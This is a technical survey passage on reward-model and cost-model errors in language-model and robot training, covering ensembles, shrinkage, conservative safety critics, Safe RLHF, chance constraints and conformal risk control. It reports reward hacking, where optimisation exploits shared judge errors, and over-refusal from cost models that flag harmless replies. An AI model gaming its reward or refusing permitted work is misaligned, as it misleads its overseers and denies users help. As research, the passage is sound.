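If b and eᵢ each have a standard deviation of 1 and the system picks the best-looking of 1,000 equally good answers, a single model overrates its choice by 4.58 on average. The mean of five models overrates its choice by 3.55, and the mean of infinitely many by 3.24. Adding models can remove only the error they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a general version of this argument and concludes that low disagreement shows consistency but not correctness.

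Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. In human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble's members had all learned to associate these features with high reward. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can make the same extrapolation error.

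Using more varied models helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In one summarization test, answers picked by five separately pretrained models beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different developers, but the training reward still kept rising after accuracy on school math problems had begun to fall.

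Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a doubt shared by several judges led the model trained on their scores to refuse, and using a jury did not prevent this. If all the judges rate chemistry questions as slightly too risky, lowering scores where they disagree won't correct the error.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to measure how unusual an answer is, which can expose an error even when all the models agree. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

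On school math problems, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best, but only 71.5% when it had 512 answers to choose from. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, the reward model's accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised it to 11%, but the reward model was so misleading on these tasks that the penalty alone did better, at 22.1%.

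These tests used a small language model and tasks with checkable answers. A familiar answer can still be harmful. If the original model often wrote recipes for toxic gas, such a recipe would get almost no penalty. Penalizing everything unusual also excludes answers that are unusual because they are good. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), whose method limits how far the selected answers as a group may drift from the model's normal output.

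Other recent methods use uncertainty during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain rewards less influence and reports less exploitation of reward errors on three data sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also discounts rewards on which human annotators disagree. It is unclear which measure of uncertainty developers should use. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four measures and found that none was consistently best and that the choice of starting model often mattered more. It did not test them in reinforcement learning, where optimization searches most intensively for errors.

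### Shrinking extreme estimates instead

Bayesian statisticians have a different remedy, which needs no deliberate bias. Suppose the true rewards of a group of answers are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the errors in the estimates have variance σ². As in regression calibration, the best guess at an answer's true reward is then

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m).

This pulls every estimate toward the group's average, and noisy estimates move the most. With costs, it raises estimates that are suspiciously low.

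An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the scores that an answer might have received, but a system that selects by score needs estimates that are right on average over all the answers that received the same score. The Bayesian estimate removes the optimizer's curse because it has this second property, which is closely related to calibration. So the curse is not an argument against accurate estimates if "accurate" means calibrated on the answers from which the system selects.

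If the true rewards of the 100 unfamiliar answers instead vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 3.55. The formula halves it to 1.77, which is also the average true reward of that answer, so the halved estimate is right on average. Choosing that answer over the familiar one with reward 1 is correct. When the assumptions are right, pessimism only lowers the reward. A rule that subtracts three standard deviations of error from the raw estimate would choose the familiar answer about four times in five and earn only about 1.25 on average.

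Suppose the developer makes the same assumptions, but the unfamiliar answers are all worth exactly 0, as in the first version of the example. Even after halving the estimates, the system picks an unfamiliar answer 90% of the time. A hierarchical model, one of the two remedies in *The optimizer's curse*, can often correct this by learning τ² from the scores. If the 100 estimates have a variance of about 1 and the developer knows that the errors alone have a variance of 1, the true rewards must be nearly equal, and the model shrinks all the estimates almost to 0. But if the developer believes that the error variance is 0.25, the model shrinks the estimates by only a quarter, which leaves the highest at about 1.9, and the system still picks it.

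Shrinkage doesn't automatically solve the case with four answers either. Suppose a Bayesian's prior for the weight of exact quantities has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If answer 2 wins the single vote, the estimated weight rises to about 0.4, and answer 1 still looks best. Someone with a prior mean of −1 would end at about −0.4 and choose answer 4. The data is the same in both cases, so prior knowledge prevents the mistake.

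Shared errors are even harder to deal with. A correct Bayesian model would include uncertainty about b, and that uncertainty wouldn't shrink as the ensemble grew. To estimate b, the developer needs judgments from outside the ensemble on the kinds of answers that training produces, and past data may contain few such judgments.

The choice between shrinkage and pessimism therefore depends on how far the developer trusts the assumptions behind the uncertainty estimate. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty for uncertainty by assuming that an adversary picks the true reward. If they instead treat e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and average over the uncertainty, the penalty becomes a bonus. Training favors answers whose reward is overestimated, even though it isn't literally an adversary, so a bonus for uncertainty is hard to defend where a mistake could be harmful. Some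 methods, such as conservative safety critics, go further and train the cost model itself to overestimate harm.

Better data can make the choice less important. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of answers whose differences the existing data covers worst. In the four-answer case, that means asking about exact quantities. With 25 votes between answers 2 and 3 instead of one, the chance that the majority favors answer 2 falls from 27% to less than 1%, and the greedy policy rarely makes the serious mistake. Developers would have to repeat this as training continues, because the model may next exploit another feature that annotators have hardly ever compared.

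## Cost models that deliberately overestimate harm

Pessimistic rules adjust a finished estimate, but a developer can also train the cost model itself to overestimate harm. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) for simulated robots that learn by trial and error. The robots' only safety signal was whether they had failed, for instance by falling over. The researchers aimed to reduce failures during training as well as afterward.

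### How a conservative safety critic works

A safety critic is a cost model for sequences of actions. It estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the robot will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Ordinary training moves each estimate toward a target T, which combines what happened next with the critic's own estimate for the following state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a second term, so that training minimizes

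½ × average of (Q − T)² + α × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the current policy's actions).

The added term lowers the estimates for actions in the robot's records and raises them for actions that its current policy would choose. The weight α sets the strength of the effect. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which uses the opposite sign to understate rewards.

If the critic can set the estimate for every action separately, one round of training gives

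Q = T + α × (π/μ − 1),

where π is how often the current policy takes the action in that state and μ is how often the action appears in the records. Take a robot that can pass a hazard by a shortcut or a detour, both with a true failure probability of 5%, and let α be 0.1:

| Action | Share in records | Share under current policy | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 20% | 60% | 5% | 25% |
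| Detour | 80% | 40% | 5% | 0% |

On average, the critic overestimates the risk of what the policy now does (15% instead of 5%), but it underestimates the risk of the detour. The size of the bias depends only on how familiar an action is, so an action that the policy takes exactly as often as before gets no extra caution, however dangerous it is.

### Where the overestimate affects behavior

The critic influences the robot both when training updates the policy and when the robot acts. For the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the advantage, which is an action's Q minus the average Q under the old policy. They require that

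failure rate of the old policy + (average advantage of the new policy) / (1 − γ) ≤ χ,

where χ is the limit on the probability of failure and γ is a discount factor, 0.99 in their experiments, that gives later events less weight. Because the advantage is a difference, a uniform overestimate would cancel out here, as it does in comparisons.

The critic's overestimate is uneven, so it does not cancel in the subtraction that gives the advantage. If the records in the example come from the old policy, the new policy's true advantage is 0, but the estimated advantage is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The method measures the current failure rate without bias and exaggerates only the increase that a change in behavior would bring. If Δ is the size of the exaggeration, the effect is like reducing the limit from χ to χ − Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a Δ of 0.0001 turns a 3% limit into a 2% limit. A fixed reduction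 could not replace the overestimate, because Δ grows as the policy moves away from recorded behavior. The effect also fades as training settles, because the policy changes less and more of the records come from its own actions.

Before acting, the robot samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if Q is at most (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the last round). With a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, that cutoff is 0.02%. A uniform overestimate can change which actions pass this test, and a large one would block them all. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore let the robot sample at most 100 actions and, if none passes, take the one with the lowest Q. That choice depends only on how the actions rank, so a uniform overestimate cancels out again. Picking the lowest of 100 estimates also brings back the optimizer's curse.

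They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, δ limits how far one update may change the policy, and ε is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. The overestimate is meant to offset the error from judging a new policy by the old one's experience. The guarantee is weak because, with the paper's setting of δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε. Even an ε of 0.01 adds 14 to what is supposed to be a probability, and Δ would have to reach 0.14 to cancel it. In the paper's worst case, Δ would have to exceed 28, which is impossible for a difference between probabilities.

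### Fewer failures, for uncertain reasons

The experiments are more encouraging. In five simulated tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods and performed about as well or better. A point-like robot and a car had to cross mazes with traps, a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it and keep another block inside a marked area while pushing it, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning.

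Even with the limit at zero, the robots failed quite often early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate and could learn to predict failures only from examples of them. Giving it 1,000 labeled examples in advance reduced failures in the car task.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the overestimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. If a hundredfold change in the strength of the bias makes so little difference, the rejection of risky actions may account for much of the success. A run with α at zero would have been a better test, but zero was not among the values tried. The closest comparison is with an earlier method that also used a safety critic but relied on disagreement among 20 models instead of a deliberate bias. Its failure rate also came close to zero, but much later in training, which is some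 evidence for the bias.

### A language model's cost model that flags harmless replies

The Safe RLHF cost model of Dai and colleagues has no deliberate bias. If annotators judge reply A more harmful than reply B, its training loss for the pair is

−log σ(C_A − C_B) − log σ(s_A × C_A) − log σ(s_B × C_B),

where C is a reply's cost, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is 1 for a reply labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two push unsafe replies above zero and safe replies below it, with equal force.

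Yet Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that this model greatly overstates harm. On 1,000 replies from Dai and colleagues' own test data, it flagged all 534 unsafe replies but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Pandit and colleagues also trained a plain classifier on the same data, using only the safe and unsafe labels. It flagged 22 safe replies and missed 8 unsafe ones.

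They attribute many of the false alarms to trigger words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF model scores the reply 0.80, and any score above 0 counts as unsafe. The main version of the new model, trained on the team's own labeled data, scores it 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example, the Safe RLHF model flags a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A language model trained against such scores would be penalized for explaining its refusals.

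Pandit and colleagues also blame the comparisons. When annotators judge one harmless reply more harmful than another, the first term of the loss raises the cost of the reply judged more harmful. Since K replies allow K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but have only K labels, the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their toy example, the cost of the safer of two harmless replies is fixed at −0.9, and with about five replies the cost of the other rises to 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

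This explanation doesn't fit the loss above, which counts the labels again each time a pair appears. If the safer reply's cost is fixed at −0.9, the best cost C for the other reply solves σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C is −0.45, and more comparisons of the same kind don't change it. Comparisons can therefore make a harmless reply look less safe, but they can't raise its cost above zero unless the developer gives them more weight than labels. Trigger words are a more plausible cause, perhaps along with a badly placed zero point. No unsafe reply scored below zero, so a higher cutoff might have correctly classified many of the safe replies.

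The overestimate also didn't make the trained language model safer. Human reviewers rated 64.0% of answers safe when Pandit and colleagues trained with the old cost model and the old training method. Replacing only the cost model raised the share to 75.3%. Also replacing the training method with one that applies a fixed penalty to any average cost above the limit raised it to 93.6%, and 90.3% of answers were both safe and helpful. The prompts came from the team's own collection, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts. But a cost model that flags nearly everything provides little training signal favoring harmless answers over harmful ones, so a more accurate model plausibly improved safety.

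Pandit and colleagues did keep some caution in the labels. Their stated rule marks a reply as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user intends. Read literally, the rule would cover advice on which household chemicals to keep apart, although their annotation guidelines count educational replies as safe.

### When comparisons understate the average cost

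Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) applied the same way of learning costs to robots and found the opposite problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, they argue that cost models based on the Bradley-Terry model understate harm when costs are heavy-tailed, meaning a few cases are far worse than the rest. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterward, so most of its runs have low costs and a few have very high ones.

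If a robot limited to an average of 20 collisions per run has 10 collisions in each of nine runs and 150 in a tenth, its average is 24, which violates the limit. A cost model could score the nine runs at −2 and the bad run at 4. It would then rank every run correctly and put each on the right side of zero, but the average score would be −1.4, so the robot would seem to comply. The bad run would need a score above 18 to make the average positive. Training does almost nothing to push the score that high, because the loss on an unsafe run is already below 0.02 at a score of 4.

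Li and colleagues change the loss for unsafe runs from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ). Training then pushes the cost of unsafe runs above a margin δ instead of just above zero. They call the band between 0 and δ a dead zone. The loss for safe runs stays the same.

The effect is easiest to see for runs that look alike to the model, some of which are safe and some unsafe. If p is the share of unsafe runs, the best cost under these terms alone satisfies p × σ(δ − C) = (1 − p) × σ(C), which gives:

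| Share unsafe | No dead zone | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | −2.91 | −2.90 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.91 | 4.90 |

The dead zone adds nearly δ to the cost of runs that are almost certainly unsafe and hardly changes the cost of runs that are probably safe. It also lowers the boundary, which is the share of unsafe runs at which the cost crosses zero. With δ = 1, the boundary is 41% instead of 50%, as if a missed harm counted about 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. The boundary never falls below one third, however large δ is, so blocking at a 1% chance of harm still requires an explicit threshold.

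Li and colleagues compared four methods on six simulated robot tasks, using labels from programs that knew the true costs. The method of Dai and colleagues, adapted for robots, exceeded the true limit in five tasks. Its learned costs nevertheless averaged close to their own limit of zero in the three tasks where the paper reports them. In one of these, which required pressing buttons among moving obstacles, the robot averaged 50.8 collisions against a limit of 40. The version with the dead zone stayed within the limit in all six tasks. Compared with a robot trained on the true costs, it lost little reward in two tasks, 10–13% in three, and about a third in one that involved pushing a box.

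In the button task, the standard cost model classified 82% of runs correctly and the model with the dead zone classified 80% correctly, yet only the robot trained on the standard model violated the limit. A developer who checks only how often a cost model classifies cases correctly can miss an error in its estimate of the average cost, which an expected-cost constraint depends on.

### Whether the dead zone corrects a bias or adds one

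Li and colleagues prove that unsafe runs get higher costs with a dead zone than without one, but this holds for every positive δ, including values that are far too large, so the proof doesn't settle the question. Their experiments with different values of δ are more informative. The table gives the results for a goal-reaching task and the box-pushing task. "Mismatch" is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions.

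| δ | Goal: collisions (limit 20) | Reward | Mismatch | Push: collisions (limit 35) | Reward | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 4.2 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 3.8 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 3.2 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 3.0 | 23.6 |

As δ rises to 1, the learned costs get closer to the true ones, so the dead zone is correcting an underestimate. At δ = 2, the mismatch grows again and the robot earns less reward because it stays well below the limit, so some of the margin is a bias toward caution. The right δ depends on the task, and in these experiments the researchers could check it against true costs that a developer wouldn't normally have.

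During training, Li and colleagues therefore adjust δ so that the share of runs the model flags as unsafe matches the share annotators label unsafe. If the model flags too many, δ should shrink. This calibrates the model without biasing it toward caution. The adjustment also counts unsafe runs without measuring how bad they are. In the example with ten runs, the model flags the correct share, one in ten, but still understates the average. A dead zone of δ = 1 would not fix that. The safe and unsafe terms raise each score by less than δ, so if one run in ten is unsafe, a δ of 1 raises the average by only about 0.1.

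Li and colleagues also tested whether lowering the limit would work as well as the dead zone. With the standard cost model and limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20, the robots had fewer collisions, but the tradeoff between collisions and reward was worse than with the dead zone. Li and colleagues also argue that someone who learns the constraint from labels doesn't know the true limit and so can't reduce it. This argument is less convincing, because a developer could lower the limit on the learned score until the share of unsafe runs was acceptable, using the same labels they use to adjust δ.

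The dead zone's advantage depends on accurate labels. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the preference labels in the goal task, the mismatch was 36.8 with the dead zone and 60.1 without it. With 30% corrupted, the figures were 82.8 and 79.6, so the advantage disappeared. In a driving task, where lanes and safe distances limit how much costs can vary, the dead zone made almost no difference to the mismatch even with perfect labels.

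Evidence on language models is thin. Li and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Dai and colleagues' data and had another language model judge the answers. Against a common baseline, the answers won 82.1% of comparisons for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and did slightly better on helpfulness. But their method also includes a term that spreads the costs out to give training a clearer signal, and the test didn't separate the effect of that term from the effect of overestimating harm. A single chatbot answer also doesn't set off a chain of events the way one collision leads to others, so its costs may not have the same kind of heavy tail.

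One cost model can make both of the errors that Pandit and Li and their colleagues found, even though their findings seem to conflict. It might give nine harmless replies a cost of 0.2 when the correct value is −1, and one disastrous reply a cost of 1 when the correct value is 30. Nine of the ten verdicts are false alarms, yet the average cost is 0.28 instead of 2.1. As with a risk curve flattened by noisy inputs, adding the same amount to every cost can't correct both errors, and here all nine false alarms would remain. A developer should therefore measure the errors separately for mild and severe cases before deciding to add caution.

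### Overestimation as a side effect

Some cost models overestimate harm even though nobody chose a safety margin. In *Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask annotators to label whole stretches of behavior as safe or unsafe, then infer a cost of 0 or 1 for each step. A stretch is safe only if every step in it is safe. Fitting that condition directly is hard, so they use a simpler surrogate loss that gives every step the label of its stretch, which means even safe steps in an unsafe stretch are labeled unsafe.

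The model then assigns a cost to harmless steps because of what happens around them. If a robot's ordinary approach to an obstacle appears in 60 unsafe stretches and 40 safe ones, the model gives the approach a cost of 1. The problem disappears when each stretch is a single step and gets worse as stretches become longer.

Li and colleagues included this method in their comparison. In the goal task, its learned cost averaged 89.5, while the robot had only 8.2 collisions against a limit of 20. The robot earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for a robot trained on the true costs. In the button task, the reward was negative. The comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because the annotations covered long runs, whereas Chirra and colleagues had used step-by-step feedback for complex tasks. Still, it shows that a developer has little control over this kind of caution. The amount of caution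 depends on how long the labeled stretches are and how often harmless steps occur near harmful ones, not on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm.

### Safer behavior leaves less to learn from

Every method in this section learns where the boundary lies from examples of harm. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimate of what is safe gets worse and the policy may start to violate its constraints again. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox.

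Their analysis uses a score for each state equal to the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 10 steps away gives a score of 0.90, one 100 steps away gives 0.37, and a state that never leads to a violation scores 0. If the score is estimated from K sampled runs, and N has mean m and standard deviation v, the expected relative error is at most

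|ln γ| × v / √K + (ln γ)² × v² / γ^m.

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so m rises. Yang and colleagues prove that v also rises or stays the same, under conditions that apply to states far from a violation. With 100 runs, the error is at most about 9% when the mean is 50 steps and the standard deviation is 20, but the bound rises to more than 2,000% when the mean is 300 and the standard deviation is 100.

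The theorem limits the size of the error but not its direction. A larger limit also doesn't prove that the actual error is larger, so the evidence for the paradox is mainly experimental. In 14 simulated robot tasks, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all cases by the end of training, but some robots still had sudden bursts of them.

Yang and colleagues then added a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first. It collects half of the data whenever more than 95% of recent states are safe, and the training procedure reweights its data to match what the first policy would encounter. In most tasks, this produced about ten times as many violations to learn from with the same total amount of data. In the four tasks where they measured the errors, the estimates became much more accurate, with errors clustered around zero. Across all 14 tasks,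 the first policy had the lowest average cost of the nine methods compared and nearly the highest reward.

A deliberate overestimate would not have achieved this, because the estimates can be wrong in either direction. It can also worsen the shortage of data, because a robot that avoids every doubtful action collects no data on which ones were harmless. Keeping old failures in the training data helps, though they come from earlier policies that failed in cruder ways.

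The second policy is meant for simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Language model developers can similarly have a model write harmful answers and label them without showing them to users. These answers help only if they resemble what the deployed model might write. A collection of crude recipes for toxic gas, for example, would do little to show where careful safety advice turns into instructions for making the gas.

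## Chance constraints and confidence bounds

An expected-cost constraint limits average harm, but people who worry about dangerous recipes usually want to know how often the system will produce one. A chance constraint limits that frequency directly:

P(cost > 0) ≤ ε,

where a cost above 0 counts as harmful and ε is the share of harmful outcomes the designer will accept. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in 1959 in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, as a way to plan industrial operations under uncertainty. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, give the example of an electric utility that produces power as cheaply as it can while keeping the probability of a shortage at peak demand below a set level.

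A stricter rule would forbid all harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) favors such a rule for language models, so that safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. But if harm scores follow a normal distribution, some answers will score above 0 however low the average is. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe a chance constraint as a compromise with the stricter rule, which can be too costly or impossible to follow.

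Three claims about a model are easy to confuse: that its average harm score is below 0, that at most 5% of its answers are harmful, and that a test has shown one of these with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test, not the model's answers. A model that breaks the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

### One model under several limits

Suppose the costs of a model's answers are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, and an answer is harmful if its cost is above 0. The model meets a limit of 0 on the average cost, but 31% of its answers are harmful because 0 is only half a standard deviation above the mean.

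Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed that one can sometimes replace a chance constraint with an ordinary limit that contains no random quantities. For normal costs and an ε of 5%, that limit is

mean + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0,

so the mean can be at most −3.29.

A chance constraint ignores how bad the harmful answers are. If 96% of a model's answers cost −5 and 4% cost 100, the average is −0.8 and only 4% of answers are harmful, so the model meets both limits. The 95% conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 5% of answers, which here is 79. One can calculate it as the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

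t + (average of max(cost − t, 0)) / ε.

As t rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(cost > t)/ε. The sum is therefore smallest when P(cost > t) = ε. At that point t is the 95% quantile, and the second term is the average amount by which the worst 5% of costs exceed it. Since CVaR is never below the quantile, a model whose CVaR is at most 0 also satisfies the chance constraint. For normal costs, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean can be at most −4.13.

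Designers also use CVaR because chance constraints are hard to optimize. The set of permitted choices can be nonconvex, and checking a single choice may take a long simulation. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that CVaR gives the least cautious constraint in a family of easier substitutes. Part of the additional caution therefore comes from making the computation easier, even where the designer has no special concern about severe harms.

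All of this assumes that costs are normally distributed. If the designer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality still guarantees that the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 5% gives k = √19 = 4.36, so the mean can be at most −8.72. The limit is this low because the inequality also covers a distribution in which 95% of answers cost −9.18 and the other 5% cost almost exactly 0. Knowing that the distribution has a single peak rules out this case and raises the permitted mean to −5.62.

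| Requirement | What the designer knows | Highest permitted mean | Harmful share if costs are in fact normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0 | mean | 0 | 50% |
| At most 5% harmful | normal, standard deviation 2 | −3.29 | 5% |
| Worst 5% average at most 0 | normal, standard deviation 2 | −4.13 | 2% |
| At most 5% harmful | one peak, standard deviation 2 | −5.62 | 0.25% |
| At most 5% harmful | standard deviation 2 | −8.72 | 1 in 150,000 |

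The second, fourth and fifth rows have the same goal, so their differences come entirely from what the designer knows. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a similar effect in a study of scheduling power plants with uncertain wind, where assuming a distribution with a single peak made the plan consistently cheaper. A designer who studies how harm is distributed can therefore be less cautious without accepting more of it.

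### Confidence from a finite test

In practice, the designer must estimate the mean and standard deviation from a sample. Suppose 100 sampled answers have a standard deviation of 2. To be 95% confident that the true average is below 0, the designer needs a sample average of −0.33 or lower. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of answers are harmful, still assuming normally distributed costs, the designer needs −3.85 or lower. With 10,000 answers and the same standard deviation, the required averages are −0.03 and −3.34. More data removes nearly all of the margin for sampling error, but it leaves the margin of 3.29 that the chance constraint itself requires.

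An operator can bound a harm classifier's miss rate by counting misses, without assuming anything about how its scores are distributed. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A classifier that misses exactly 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching all n randomly chosen harmful cases. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the operator needs 299 harmful test cases with no misses, or 473 with only one. If 1% of traffic is harmful, reviewers must read about 30,000 requests to find 299 harmful ones.

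Such a test also rejects many classifiers that are good enough. One that misses 0.5% of harmful requests meets the goal but fails the test 78% of the time. A classifier passes nine times in ten only if it misses at most about 0.035%, so an operator with little data has to set a much stricter threshold than the goal requires. With 10,000 harmful requests to test on, the operator could accept up to 83 misses, and a classifier that misses 0.5% would almost certainly pass.

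The 299 cases are enough only if the operator fixes the threshold before looking at them. An operator who adjusts the system until it passes needs far more data, because one of the many possible adjustments may pass by luck. Nemirovski and Shapiro give a formula for problems in which a designer adjusts several quantities until no sampled case violates the limit. With 200 adjustable quantities, it takes 285,063 samples to be 99% confident that violations stay at or below 1%, and more quantities require more samples. A language model has billions of parameters, so developers need to train it on one set of data and test it on another.

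### Conformal risk control

Operators can also use the harmful cases to choose the threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in the paper of that name, does this for any error measure that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. If the loss on each case is at most B and the target is an average loss of α, the operator picks the least cautious setting for which

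(total loss on n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The loss is 1 for a missed harm and 0 otherwise, so the rule becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 299 harmful cases and a target of 1%, the operator can pick a threshold that misses two of them.

To see why this works, suppose the operator already had the next harmful case and picked the least cautious threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases to at most α. If the next case is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α. In practice, the operator doesn't have the next case and assumes that the system will miss it, which makes the threshold at least as strict. This deliberate bias toward caution shrinks as data accumulates. For continuous scores and independent cases, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below α.

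The rule accepts two misses in 299 cases where the earlier test accepted none, because its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees only that the miss rate will average at most 1% over all the sets of calibration cases the operator might have drawn. For any one set, the threshold that misses two of 299 cases has about a 42% chance of missing more than 1% of future harms. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of each growth's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the target. An operator who will choose a threshold once and keep it for a year may prefer the stricter, earlier test.

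The method also partly supports the "pessimistic threshold" of *Beyond Red-Teaming*, which lets no known harmful example through. With n known examples, the next harmful request has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of getting through.

Both results depend on exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses conformal risk control to design automatic controllers, defines this to mean that reordering the calibration and test cases doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Harmful requests often break this condition, because attackers look for wordings that the classifier misses. If 5% of new harmful requests use a trick that always works and the rest resemble the old ones, a miss rate of 1% rises to 5.95%, no matter how many old cases the operator used. Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of requests by giving more weight to cases that have become more common,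 but a new trick has no old cases to weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are not exchangeable.

The rule also requires that more caution never increase the loss. This holds when the loss counts only missed harms, but fails when it also counts needless refusals, because a stricter threshold causes more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can then exceed its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces this requirement with stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case has little effect on how well the chosen setting performs.

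### A training method that can refuse to return a model

Chittepu and colleagues apply a confidence bound to a whole language model with HC-RLHF, an extension of Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. The user sets a limit τ on average cost and an acceptable probability of failure δ. HC-RLHF divides the prompts into two sets, trains a candidate model on one and tests it on the other.

The first section introduced the inflated limit that the candidate has to meet in training:

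average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The factor K is four times the t-test margin for the answers in a training batch plus twice the margin for the test set. Chittepu and colleagues chose these multiples by trial to balance safety and helpfulness. They inflate the margins because training repeatedly checks new versions of the model against the same prompts, so a version can look safe by luck. With 128 answers per batch, 4,000 test prompts and a δ of 10%, K is about 0.5. If the limit is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, the training target is therefore an average cost of about −1.

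The final test is less demanding. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the method calculates an upper confidence bound:

average + t × standard deviation / √m,

where m is the number of test prompts and t is about 1.28 for a δ of 10%. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 2, the margin is only 0.04. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can collect more data or keep the old model.

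The proof is that the method can return a model whose true average is over the limit only if the upper bound is below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. The t-test assumes that the sample average is approximately normal, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also describe an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs stay within a known range. If that range is −10 to 10, the margin grows from 0.04 to 0.34.

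In the proof, "No Solution Found" is safe by definition, although the old model may not meet the limit. Retraining until a candidate passes also weakens the guarantee. If ten candidates each have an average just over the limit and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

### How HC-RLHF performed

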